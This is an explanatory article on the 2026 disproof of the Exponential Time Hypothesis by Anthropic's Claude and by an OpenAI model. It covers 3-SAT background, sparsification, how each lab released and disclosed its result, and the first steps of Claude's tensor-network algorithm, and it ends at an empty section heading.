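# Anthropic's same-day disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by a Claude model

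## What the Exponential Time Hypothesis says and what disproves it

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a conjecture in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem that computer scientists have used since the early 1970s as a standard example of a task that is easy to state but apparently slow to solve. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego, proposed the hypothesis in 1999, building on work with Francis Zane, and researchers relied on it for the next 27 years. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved it. Late the same day, US Pacific time, Anthropic published a second disproof, *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), found by an internal research version of its Claude model. Each disproof is an algorithm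 that solves 3-SAT faster than would be possible if ETH were true. The size of the speedup matters, because researchers had already been finding faster 3-SAT algorithms for decades without disproving the hypothesis.

### A 3-SAT formula solved by hand

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition, called a clause, joins three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables meets every clause at once. Take four variables and five clauses:

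1. a or b or c
2. not a or b or d
3. not b or not c or d
4. not a or not b or not d
5. a or not c or not d

When a is true, clauses 1 and 5 hold whatever the other variables are. If b is also true, clause 4 forces d to be false, and clause 3 then forces c to be false, which gives one setting that works. If b is false, clause 2 forces d to be true, and c can take either value, which gives two more. When a is false, clauses 2 and 4 hold. If c is true, clause 5 forces d to be false, and clause 3 then forces b to be false, which gives one setting. If c is false, clause 1 forces b to be true, and d can take either value, which gives two more.

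The formula therefore has six satisfying settings out of a possible 16. For 3-SAT the answer is "yes", and the first setting was enough to establish it. For the counting version, #3-SAT, the answer is six. #3-SAT is at least as hard as 3-SAT, because anyone who can count the satisfying settings can decide whether one exists by checking whether the count is above zero. Both labs' algorithms count the satisfying settings.

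When each clause has at most k variables, the problem is called k-SAT and its formulas are called k-CNF formulas. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that a computer can solve 2-SAT in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the input's length, but nobody has found a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT. Such a method would also give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and would settle the P versus NP question by proving that P = NP.

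The obvious method for 3-SAT is exhaustive search, which tries all 2^n settings of the n variables. The example above takes 16 trials. A formula with 100 variables takes about 10^30, and a machine that tested a trillion a second would need about 40 billion years.

### What ETH rules out

*Complexity of k-SAT* (Impagliazzo and Paturi, 1999) states the hypothesis using s_k, the infimum of all δ for which some algorithm solves k-SAT in O(2^(δn)) time. Algorithms can achieve exponents arbitrarily close to s_k, but none need achieve s_k itself. Exhaustive search shows that s_k is at most 1. ETH is the conjecture that s_k > 0 for every k ≥ 3. For 3-SAT, this means that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case.

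ETH is a claim about the "worst case", so it requires only that every algorithm be slow on some formulas. It is compatible with the fact that SAT-solving programs often succeed quickly on very large formulas in practice. ETH also says only that "some constant" c exists. Impagliazzo and Paturi did not commit themselves to a value, so a faster algorithm lowers the upper limit on c but need not disprove the hypothesis. An algorithm that takes 1.3^n steps is far faster than exhaustive search, but 1.3^n equals 2^(0.379n), so c could still be 0.3. If someone then reduced the time to 1.01^n, which equals 2^(0.0144n), c could still be 0.01.

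To disprove ETH an algorithm has to get below 2^(cn) for every positive c, however small. Subexponential time, written 2^(o(n)), does this. The notation o(n) stands for any quantity that grows more slowly than every fixed fraction of n, such as the square root of n, or n divided by its logarithm. The difference shows up when the exponent is divided by n:

| Running time | Exponent ÷ n at n = 1,000 | at n = 1,000,000 | at n = 10^12 |
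|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n (exhaustive search) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3^n | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| 2^(n/log₂ n) | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 2^(√n) | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

In the first two rows the ratio stays constant, which is consistent with ETH. In the last two it falls towards zero and eventually drops below any positive c, which disproves ETH even if the fall is very slow. The running time does not have to be anywhere near polynomial. Although ETH would have implied that P and NP differ, its failure does not imply that they are equal, so P versus NP remains open.

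Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, distinguishes the original ETH from a "uniform" version that rules out only a single algorithm running in 2^(o(n)) time. The original would also be disproved by a collection of separate algorithms, one running in 2^(cn) time for each c > 0, even if there were no way to combine them into one. Each lab produced a single subexponential algorithm, which disproves both versions.

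All earlier 3-SAT algorithms only reduced the base of the exponential. The simplest way to do this is to take one clause at a time. Its three variables have eight settings and the clause excludes one, so an algorithm can branch over the other seven and repeat, which takes about 7^(n/3), or 1.913^n, steps. *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (Vassilevska Williams and Williams, 2024) opens with this argument and surveys methods that beat exhaustive search for every k. In 1985 Monien and Speckenmeyer published a better branching rule that lowered the base to the golden ratio, about 1.618. Schiermeyer reached 1.579 in 1993 and 1.497 in 1996. Schöning's 1999 random walk starts from a random setting and repeatedly picks a violated clause and flips one of its variables, restarting when it fails; its base is 4/3. In 1998 Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane had introduced the method now known as PPSZ, which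 goes through the variables in random order, inferring each value where it can and otherwise flipping a coin. Its base was about 1.308 for formulas with exactly one satisfying setting, and Hertli extended that bound to all formulas in 2011. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, gives the record in August 2026 as about 1.307031578^n, which Jiang and Cai had reached in July by improving the previous record in its eighth decimal place. In the notation of Impagliazzo and Paturi, four decades of work had lowered the known upper bound on s_3 from 0.694 to 0.386, with most of that progress before 2000.

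### Why the number of clauses hardly matters

Papers on satisfiability state running times in terms of two quantities, the number of variables n and the number of clauses m. Research on counting satisfying assignments has often used m. For instance, *New Algorithms for #2-SAT and #3-SAT* (Peng, Sheng and Xiao, 2025) starts from a 2010 algorithm for #2-SAT that takes about 1.1892^m steps. But m can be much larger than n. With 100 variables there are 1,293,600 possible three-variable clauses, and the number grows like n^3. ETH is a statement about n, and an algorithm whose exponent is tiny compared with m may be useless when its running time is measured in n.

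The sparsification lemma, proved by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane (2001) in *Which Problems Have Strongly Exponential Complexity?*, closes this gap. For every k and every ε greater than 0, there is a constant C such that any k-CNF formula on n variables is equivalent to an "or" of at most 2^(εn) formulas, each with at most Cn clauses. An algorithm can write these out in about 2^(εn) time. The original formula can be satisfied exactly when at least one of the sparse formulas can.

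The proof splits the formula wherever many clauses share a variable or a pair of variables. Suppose that the variable a occurs in a thousand clauses of the form (a or p₁ or q₁), (a or p₂ or q₂) and so on. The procedure makes two copies of the formula. In one, a is true and the thousand clauses disappear. In the other, each of the thousand shrinks to a two-variable clause, (p₁ or q₁), (p₂ or q₂) and so on, which must hold if a is false. The procedure treats shared pairs of variables in the same way, and it stops when no variable or pair is shared by too many clauses, at which point the formula is sparse. The proof must also show that the copies do not multiply too fast. A split that produces a thousand short clauses makes a great deal of progress, since short clauses soon shrink to single variables and fix their values. Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that such splits can occur only a small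 fraction of n times along any chain of splits, and that the length of the chain is proportional to n. Few enough chains meet these limits to keep the total number of copies below 2^(εn).

Sparsification adds a factor of 2^(εn) to the running time, and C grows steeply as ε shrinks. This overhead is acceptable for ETH. To beat a threshold of 2^(cn), one picks ε smaller than c, sparsifies, and runs an algorithm that is subexponential in n + m on each piece. Since m is at most Cn in each piece, each takes 2^(o(n)) time and the total stays under the threshold. Anyone studying ETH can therefore take m to be proportional to n. The overhead does cause difficulties for statements finer than ETH, as a footnote in *Single-Exponential FPT Algorithms for Minimum Bisection and Matching Cut* (2026) points out.

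Adding the counts for the sparse formulas would count a setting twice if it satisfied two of them. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a later version of the lemma, in which no setting satisfies more than one of the formulas.

### The strong version, and why it falls too

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) holds that for every ε greater than 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) time. In other words, s_k approaches 1 as k grows, and exhaustive search is close to the best possible for long clauses. Impagliazzo and Paturi listed finding evidence for this as an open problem in their 1999 paper. The known algorithms made SETH a natural guess. According to *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, backtracking, local search and an algebraic approach all gave the same form of bound for k-SAT,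 2^(n(1−1/O(k))), in which the saving over exhaustive search approaches zero as k increases.

SETH implies ETH, so a disproof of ETH disproves both. SETH concerns large k and ETH concerns 3-SAT, but the sparsification lemma connects them. Suppose SETH is true and 3-SAT has a subexponential algorithm. By SETH, there is some k for which k-SAT needs at least, say, 2^(n/2) steps. Any k-CNF formula can be sparsified with a small ε so that each piece has at most Cn clauses. The long clauses can then be split into short ones using new variables. For example, the clause (a or b or c or d) becomes the pair (a or b or p) and (not p or c or d). If any of the four original variables is true, p can take a value that satisfies both clauses; if all four are false, p would have to be both true and false. A clause of length k needs fewer than k new variables, so a piece with Cn clauses becomes a 3-SAT formula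 with at most n + kCn variables, which is a fixed multiple of n. The subexponential algorithm solves each of these formulas in 2^(o(n)) time, so the whole procedure takes well under 2^(n/2) steps, contradicting the lower bound for k-SAT.

Without sparsification, the argument would fail at the cutting step. A k-CNF formula can have on the order of n^k clauses, so the new 3-SAT formula could have about n^k variables. An algorithm that is subexponential in n^k may be no faster than trying all 2^n assignments.

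### Why researchers assumed ETH

Computer scientists are much better at finding fast algorithms than at proving that none exists. Nobody has proved even that 3-SAT lacks a polynomial-time algorithm. Researchers therefore usually assume that one well-studied problem is hard and derive the hardness of others from it. Assuming that P and NP differ lets them rule out polynomial-time algorithms, but not determine whether a problem takes 2^(√n) or 2^n time. They used ETH to derive more specific lower bounds on running time.

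Stearns and Hunt had proposed an earlier conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, in 1990. It is weaker than ETH and measures running time against the full length of the formula, and the 2026 algorithms do not disprove it. Impagliazzo and colleagues objected to using input length, because it depends on how the problem is written down, and preferred the size of the solution, which for 3-SAT is n. They also asked whether the constant in the exponent, which a long series of algorithms had lowered, had a limit above zero. They could not answer, but they showed that the answer is the same for a whole family of problems, including k-SAT, colouring a graph with k colours, and finding the largest clique. Impagliazzo and Paturi considered this at least intuitive evidence for ETH, since a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would imply one for every other problem in the family. *Monotone Local Search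 with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set, two standard graph problems, among those that can now also be solved in subexponential time.

The clique problem illustrates how the hypothesis implied a lower bound. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and a clique is a group of points that are all joined to one another. The graph for a 3-SAT formula has one point for each of the three entries in each clause. A line joins two points from different clauses unless they contradict each other, as "a" and "not a" do. The five-clause formula above yields 15 points. Its satisfying setting with a and b true and c and d false corresponds to a clique of five: "a" from clause 1, "b" from clause 2, "not c" from clause 3, "not d" from clause 4 and "a" from clause 5. For a formula with m clauses, the graph has 3m points, and it contains a clique of size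 m exactly when the formula has a satisfying setting. A clique algorithm that is subexponential in the number of points would therefore solve 3-SAT in 2^(o(m)) time, and after sparsification in 2^(o(n)) time. If ETH held, no such algorithm could exist.

A more refined argument applied ETH to finding cliques of a given size k. Checking every group of k points in an n-point graph takes about n^k steps, and a thousand points already contain more than 10^23 groups of ten. Under ETH, no algorithm could reduce the exponent to o(k), so checking every group was essentially the best method available.

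Brunner and colleagues estimate that "hundreds if not thousands" of lower bounds rest on ETH. The disproof removes the argument that supported these bounds but does not show that they are wrong. Two days after the announcements, Lance Fortnow remarked in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false.

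### What a proof assistant does

Both labs accompanied their papers with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that combines a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs with a program that checks them. An author, human or AI, writes the theorem in Lean's language (the formal statement) and then a proof in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Authors can mark gaps with the placeholder "sorry" while they work, so readers of a finished proof check that no placeholder remains and that the proof relies on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof Claude agents wrote in August 2026 meets both conditions. That proof is far more detailed than Andrew Wiles's original, which ran to 129 pages. Anthropic gives the length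 of the Lean version as 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library on which it builds.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, so people have to read its definitions themselves. For Fermat's Last Theorem the comparison is short, since the statement involves only whole numbers and powers. ETH takes more care, because the formal statement has to define what an algorithm is and what counts as one step of it. If the definition were so loose that a whole exhaustive search counted as a single step, Lean would still accept a correct proof, but the theorem would be worthless.

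## What Anthropic released, and how OpenAI's release differed

The two labs released their disproofs less than eight hours apart. Anthropic posted its files with little publicity and a three-sentence account of how the result came about. OpenAI announced its disproof with two other discoveries and had already recruited academics to help the field study it.

### From discovery to publication

Anthropic dates its model's discovery to 16 October 2026. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), a critical article from a month later, gives the same date for OpenAI's model. OpenAI's date is less certain because it comes from this article and social media posts, whereas Anthropic published its own. But it fits the timing of OpenAI's finished paper, which OpenAI dated 25 October. Novaknown cites a report in Science that a team spent ten days rewriting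 the paper's first version, which would put the start of the rewrite around 15 October, within a day of the reported discovery.

If both dates are right, the two models found their algorithms ten days before the releases, when neither lab had published anything about a disproof, so neither model could have worked from the other lab's paper.

| Event | San Francisco time | UTC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model finds its core algorithm; OpenAI's reportedly finds one too | 16 October, hour unknown | hour unknown |
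| OpenAI tells three complexity theorists about its result | before the announcement, day unknown | day unknown |
| Date on OpenAI's paper | 25 October | |
| Dan Roberts of OpenAI announces three discoveries on X | 26 October, 14:36 | 26 October, 21:36 |
| Anthropic's paper appears on the preprint site Hexagon | 26 October, 22:12 | 27 October, 05:12 |

The time of Roberts's post comes from a copy in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026). The copy already showed 1.55 million views. Hexagon timestamps each paper to the second. The two times are 7 hours and 36 minutes apart.

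Whether the labs published on the same day depends on the time zone. OpenAI published first. Both releases came out on 26 October in San Francisco and on 27 October in Beijing, but in London and New York, OpenAI's came out on 26 October and Anthropic's on 27 October. By the afternoon of 27 October in Moscow, the Russian science magazine N + 1 had reported both disproofs, with links to both papers (Самойлова, 2026, *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*).

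### Anthropic's paper and files

Anthropic posted its paper on Hexagon, a preprint site where researchers share papers before journal review. It also put the paper in formal-math, a public code repository where it keeps the Lean files.

In the abstract, Anthropic describes the algorithm as deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices, unlike Schöning's random walk or PPSZ. The paper has 92 references. Many are standard literature on satisfiability and ETH, but others cover subjects that are unusual for a paper on 3-SAT, including tensors (arrays of numbers with several indices) and the octonions (an eight-dimensional number system).

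Hexagon shows two labels at the top of the record. "Primarily AI-generated text" describes who wrote the paper, and "Human understanding: some parts" describes how much of it people understand. Taken at face value, the second label means that when Anthropic posted the paper, it did not claim that anyone on its staff understood the whole argument. The label does not specify which parts people understood, which would have helped outside readers decide where to start checking. Anthropic also released the paper's source files under a licence that lets anyone reuse and adapt the work with credit.

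The repository holds the Lean proof and a README, or introductory file. According to Novaknown, Anthropic said in the README that no machine had compared the formal statement with the paper, and it kept the file containing that statement short so that a person could. Anthropic added in an appendix to the paper that nobody was known to have done so yet. It also disclosed that AI models wrote the Lean proof and that other instances of the same models reviewed it.

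Levent Alpöge, who publicised the result in a post on X, had already been named in a dispute over who found what first. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took up a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. After that episode, people in both companies were bound to be interested in whether two similar results were really independent.

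Anthropic does not appear to have announced the ETH result on its own website, although it had announced its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem there seven weeks earlier. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), published on 4 September, named the researcher who set up the project, Tianyi Peng, and explained why he tried it. It reported that the work took 11 days and that Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. It also quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a community effort towards the same goal and had received the proof from Anthropic. Without such an article, the ETH release had no equivalent place for the project's history or an outside expert's opinion. The reason may simply be haste, since OpenAI had announced its own result that afternoon, but Anthropic has not explained the difference.

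### The provenance statement

In its three-sentence account of the discovery on Hexagon, Anthropic says that an "internal Claude research model" found the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Anthropic says its researchers worked with Claude to improve the presentation. It also acknowledges that OpenAI has claimed a similar result, reached "independently and concurrently".

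Anthropic applies the first sentence only to the "core algorithm". A disproof of ETH also needs a proof that the algorithm always gives the right count and runs in subexponential time. The statement leaves open whether the model produced all of this on 16 October or found the main idea then and left some of the proof for later. The difference matters for judging how complete a piece of research the model can produce unaided.

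The figure of 14 million tokens has the same limit, because it covers only finding the core algorithm. A token is on average about three quarters of an English word, so the model wrote the equivalent of roughly ten million words at that stage. The figure excludes the Lean proof, which AI models also wrote, and the later work with researchers on the presentation. The total amount of AI work behind the release was therefore larger, but Anthropic has not said by how much.

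Somebody had to set the model running and either choose the problem or build a system that chose it, so "no human input" most naturally means that nobody supplied mathematical ideas or steered the model once it had started. Anthropic's much fuller account of an earlier result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, shows how people can still be involved when the model makes all the mathematical choices. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner then told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model that each take on part of a task. The work used 31 million output tokens over two sessions.

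Sumner contributed no mathematics, but he chose the target and decided to continue after 650 failures. If people played a similar role in the ETH run, "no human input" would be a loose description, though it would be exact if the model went from a single automated prompt to a finished algorithm. Anthropic's wording for ETH is stronger than its wording for the zeta result, which suggests that people were less involved, but Anthropic gives none of the detail needed to confirm this.

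The second sentence, about presentation, explains why the paper is labeled "primarily" rather than wholly AI-generated on Hexagon. Anthropic does not name the researchers or describe what they changed in the ten days, at most, that they had between 16 and 26 October. Improving a presentation can mean anything from reordering sections to finding a simpler proof of a difficult step. In mathematics the two are hard to separate, because rewriting an argument for clarity often exposes gaps that the author then has to fill. The paper is therefore better evidence of what Claude and the researchers could do together than of what Claude wrote on its own.

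Anthropic evidently wrote the third sentence after learning of OpenAI's result. The date of 16 October supports the word "independently", since OpenAI's paper did not become public until ten days later. The word applies to the discovery but may not apply to the final text, which Anthropic posted seven and a half hours after OpenAI's announcement. In the statement, Anthropic does not address whether anyone there consulted OpenAI's paper in that time.

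### What the statement leaves out

Anthropic did not include the prompt, the number of attempts, or the identity of the model in its statement. This limits what outsiders can conclude about Claude, but they don't need these details to check the proof that ETH is false.

OpenAI released the prompt behind an earlier proof, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined it for Scientific American. He found that most of it was "scaffolding", meaning instructions intended to make the model put in enough effort. It included an instruction to divide the work among as many as 64 parallel agents, partly because agents that check one another produce fewer false proofs. Such a prompt contains no mathematical hints, so a company could fairly describe the result as free of human ideas, but it still reflects a lot of human experience in getting models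 to work on hard problems. A prompt for ETH might also have suggested a direction, for example by asking the model to look for an algorithm rather than evidence that none exists. That alone would have been a useful hint, since most specialists expected ETH to be true.

The number of attempts matters because a lab can try many problems and publish only its successes. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, raised this about an OpenAI release at the start of August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten solutions or substantial advances on long-standing problems, and OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said on how many other problems it had spent $2,000 without making progress. Anthropic's ETH result lacks similar information about failed attempts. Using 14 million tokens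 would be remarkable if the model solved the problem on its first try, but if the successful run was one of a thousand, the total would be closer to 14 billion. The public record does not show which is nearer the truth.

In its statement, Anthropic called the model an "internal Claude research model" but did not specify whether it is an early version of a product, a system trained specially for mathematics, or something the company never intends to release. It also did not disclose how long the run lasted, whether the model could search the literature or run programs, or whether it worked as one agent or many. Without these details, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment, even approximately.

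Anthropic has been more open on other occasions. Besides the account of Sumner's two sessions, Willison mentions a project from late July in which the company used its Mythos Preview model to look for weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic disclosed that it had spent $100,000 on tokens for that project and quoted its prompts, one of which told Claude that the team was "not looking for low hanging fruit". The short ETH statement therefore departed from Anthropic's recent practice and did not reflect a fixed policy of secrecy about research models.

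### OpenAI's announcement and the preparation of its paper

OpenAI announced its ETH result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October, as the second of three discoveries. The first, in harmonic analysis, concerned local smoothing and the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about sets that contain a line segment of length one in every direction. The third, in physics, concerned the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together.

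Much of the post is about how to release such results. OpenAI regarded the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which people still have to turn into scientific understanding. It had therefore asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", each organising a group to study one of the results. The shepherds recommended a different release strategy for each field. OpenAI presented this as an experiment and as a response to feedback from academics. They already had many results to respond to, because earlier in October, as Самойлова notes, one of OpenAI's internal models had solved 372 problems from various areas of mathematics.

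For ETH, OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis. Novaknown, again citing Science, reports that the three signed no non-disclosure agreement and took no payment. That left them free to criticise the result in public. Before the release they wrote an open letter to their colleagues in theoretical computer science, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, saying that OpenAI had told them of "a claimed refutation" and that their names might appear in connection with it. They invited other researchers to help study it. On the website they opened for the purpose, they also warned readers not to take their involvement as certification of the claim.

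Impagliazzo and Paturi were sensible choices as OpenAI's reviewers because they knew the problem as well as anyone and had no obvious reason to want their own hypothesis to fail. Because they were involved early, other researchers could also send them questions and corrections. Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers, so anyone studying its paper had to organise the work themselves.

According to the report in Science, the first version of the paper that these academics helped introduce was "completely unreadable", so the team spent ten days rewriting it before OpenAI published it. This makes "raw research data" a slightly odd description. Specialists still had to absorb the argument, test it and connect it to what they already knew.

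The finished paper gives a deterministic algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of any k-CNF formula, for each fixed k. Popular AI adds that the algorithm needs only polynomial memory. In a separate note on the scope of its Lean proof, OpenAI disclosed that the proof establishes a slightly slower running time than the paper does. Both running times are fast enough to disprove ETH. Novaknown considers the gap a serious weakness because the theorem OpenAI announced is not quite the one its software checked. That criticism is fair, but it applies only to the paper's exact bound.

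### The two presentations side by side

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Claude is the only listed author of the paper; Hexagon credits Anthropic as contributor | OpenAI is the only listed author |
| Disclosure | Date of discovery, output tokens, absence of human input to the core algorithm, use of AI to write and review the Lean proof | An internal model found the result; a scope note explains how the Lean theorem differs from the paper's |
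| Claims of importance | The title describes an algorithm and does not mention ETH; Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger | The announcement has a section headed "The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false" but calls the manuscripts "raw research data" |
| Help for readers | Researchers and Claude improved the presentation; short formal statement for people to check | Ten-day rewrite; three specialists engaged before release to organise study of the result |

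The details of authorship come from secondary sources. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), lists Claude, the system that found the algorithm, as the sole author of Anthropic's paper. *ETH Is Dead* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post that a bot seems to have written, says OpenAI's paper is 67 pages long and credited to the company rather than its model. If both are right, no human signed either paper. In mathematics a named author normally answers questions about a proof and takes the blame for its errors, but readers can't learn from either byline whom to ask. OpenAI partly made up for this by involving Williams, Impagliazzo and Paturi, although they had not written the paper and did not vouch for it.

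Both companies were fairly restrained about the importance of the result in their own documents, but their staff and the press were less so. 凤凰网 quotes OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck calling it the biggest surprise he had seen in 20 years, and describes Claude's paper as one that might go down in the history of science. The companies also simplified how far the results had been checked when they spoke to journalists. Both told Science that Lean had formally verified their results. This was true of the theorems in the Lean files, but the README and the scope note contain qualifications that a reader of the news coverage could easily have missed.

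Anthropic gave more useful information about how its model reached the result, though only a date, a token count and a statement about human involvement. OpenAI's release was more helpful to people who wanted to understand the mathematics. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler follow-up proof that did not achieve the best running time. In his post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow advised readers who wanted to understand the argument to start with O'Donnell's proof.

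## Following Claude's algorithm step by step

Claude's algorithm writes the number of satisfying settings as one very large sum, then evaluates it with a method that takes relatively less computation as the formula grows. Most of the construction is bookkeeping. The algorithm repeatedly applies a new identity that replaces an awkward part of the sum with pieces that are easier to handle.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) restates the construction with explicit constants. Majdoddin wrote the paper with two of Anthropic's Claude models, so it is not a fully independent reading. But his version of the recursion reproduces a numerical remark in Anthropic's paper, and he reports that separate calculations by two other researchers, Tulsyan and Szeider, agree with his.

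### The main theorem

Majdoddin gives both parts of Anthropic's main theorem. For a k-CNF formula with m clauses, the algorithm counts the satisfying assignments in time 2^(O(km/√log m)). For a k-CNF formula with n variables and any number of clauses, it takes time 2^(O(k²n log log n/√log n)). Logarithms are to base 2. For 3-SAT, k is a constant, so the bounds become 2^(O(m/√log m)) and 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)). *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives the same bound in n for OpenAI's algorithm.

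The bound in n disproves ETH directly, because the ratio of its exponent to n tends to zero. That ratio is a constant times log log n/√log n, so it falls slowly. Without the constant, it is 0.66 when log n is 100, 0.13 when log n is 10,000 and 0.02 when log n is a million.

For formulas with at most a fixed multiple of n clauses, the bound in m gives 2^(O(n/√log n)), which is slightly better because it lacks the log log n. The core of the algorithm achieves the bound in m, and a second construction extends it to formulas with many more clauses.

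### From a formula to a network

The algorithm starts by giving every occurrence of a variable its own bit. A 3-SAT formula with m clauses has 3m occurrences, and all copies of the same variable must have the same value. To check this, d − 1 equality tests are enough for a variable that occurs d times, each comparing one occurrence with the next. The five-clause formula used to introduce 3-SAT has 15 occurrences of four variables, so it needs 11 tests.

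Each clause then gets a table that contains 1 for every combination of its three bits that satisfies the clause and 0 for the one that does not. Each equality test contributes a 1 or a 0. For any choice of all the bits, the product of these numbers is 1 if the copies agree and every clause holds, and 0 otherwise. Summing the products over all choices gives the number of satisfying settings.

Mathematicians call this arrangement a tensor network. A clause's table is a tensor with three indices, and an equality test joins an index of one table to an index of another. Contracting the network means evaluating the whole sum. Anthropic's proof expresses the counting problem as a tensor network, and the difficulty is contracting it with little computation. Copying the variables has so far made this harder, because the five-clause formula now has 2^15 combinations of bits instead of 2^4.

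The next step gives the network a standard shape. The algorithm gathers the clauses into clusters and the clusters into K groups, and treats each group as a single node. Equality tests inside a group become part of that node's table. Tests between two groups form a string of bits on the edge between them. If every pair of groups shares about the same number of bits, λ, the result is what Majdoddin calls a clique sum:

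Z = Σ (over all strings on the edges) Π (over all nodes v) W_v(strings on the edges at v)

Every node v has a table W_v indexed by the strings on its K − 1 edges. The tables can hold any numbers, so the original clauses no longer matter once the problem is in this form.

Lemma 8 of Anthropic's paper uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, to prove that a balanced grouping exists. If the clusters were sorted into groups at random, the number of bits between any two groups would usually be close to the average. The algorithm itself makes no random choices, but it could try every grouping without affecting the bound. At this stage there are 3K^8 clusters, which can be sorted into K groups in at most K^(3K^8) ways. Because Anthropic keeps K at or below m^(1/9), the logarithm of that number is at most about m^(8/9) log m.

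The time needed to compute a clique sum can be written as 2^(eK²λ), where the exponent e depends on the method. K²λ is about 2km, and k = 3 for 3-SAT, so a 3-SAT formula takes roughly 2^(6em) steps. Trying every combination of strings gives e = 1/2, because there are K(K − 1)/2 edges with λ bits each. That takes about 2^(3m) steps, which is usually far slower than exhaustive search on the original formula. Any fixed e, however small, still gives a running time of the form 2^(cm), so to disprove ETH the algorithm has to make e fall towards zero as K grows.

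### Why merging nodes is not enough

A natural way to shrink a clique sum is to merge nodes. Merging two nodes means multiplying their tables and summing over the string between them. This removes the string, but the new table has an index for every other string at either node, so tables quickly become enormous.

Suppose g² nodes are arranged in a square grid with g rows and g columns. Merging each row into one node leaves only g nodes, but it removes only the edges inside rows, which make up 1/(g + 1) of all the edges. Merging each column instead removes the same fraction. Nearly all the edges join nodes that differ in both row and column, so they remain whether the algorithm merges rows or columns.

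These edges come in pairs. Any two rows and two columns pick out four nodes at the corners of a rectangle, and the rectangle's two diagonals form a crossing. If the algorithm merges rows, both diagonals run between the upper and the lower row, so together they carry 2λ bits between the merged nodes. They also carry 2λ bits if it merges columns, which makes the total over the two directions 4λ. Anthropic's identity lowers this total, so at least one direction needs fewer than 2λ bits.

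### An identity for one crossing

The identity is easiest to see when each diagonal carries a single bit. Write x for the copy of one diagonal's bit at the top left and v for its copy at the bottom right. Write y for the copy of the other diagonal's bit at the top right and u for its copy at the bottom left. The crossing contributes the factor [x = v][y = u], where a square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Let σ(i, j) be −1 when i and j are both 1, and +1 otherwise. Let ⊕ denote addition without carrying, so that i ⊕ j is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. Then

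2[x = v][y = u] = R + C

R = [x ⊕ y = u ⊕ v] σ(x, y) σ(v, u)

C = [x ⊕ u = y ⊕ v] σ(x, u) σ(v, y)

If both pairs of copies agree, every sign in R and in C is multiplied by itself, so both terms equal 1 and the sum is 2. If exactly one pair agrees, both brackets are 0. If neither pair agrees, both brackets are 1 but R and C have opposite signs, so the two terms cancel. For instance, with x = y = 0 and u = v = 1, R is −1 and C is +1.

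In R, one sign depends only on the bits in the top row and the other only on the bits in the bottom row. The rows are linked by a single bit, the common value of x ⊕ y and u ⊕ v, so an algorithm that merges rows now carries one bit across this crossing instead of two. C has the same advantage for columns. Each term still needs two bits in its unfavourable direction, so its total over both directions falls from four bits to three, but there are now two networks instead of one.

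The signs come from the complex numbers, where i times i is −1. The terms cancel as they do in the identity (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)², where the first square on the right contributes −2abcd and the second contributes +2abcd.

### Four clauses worked by hand

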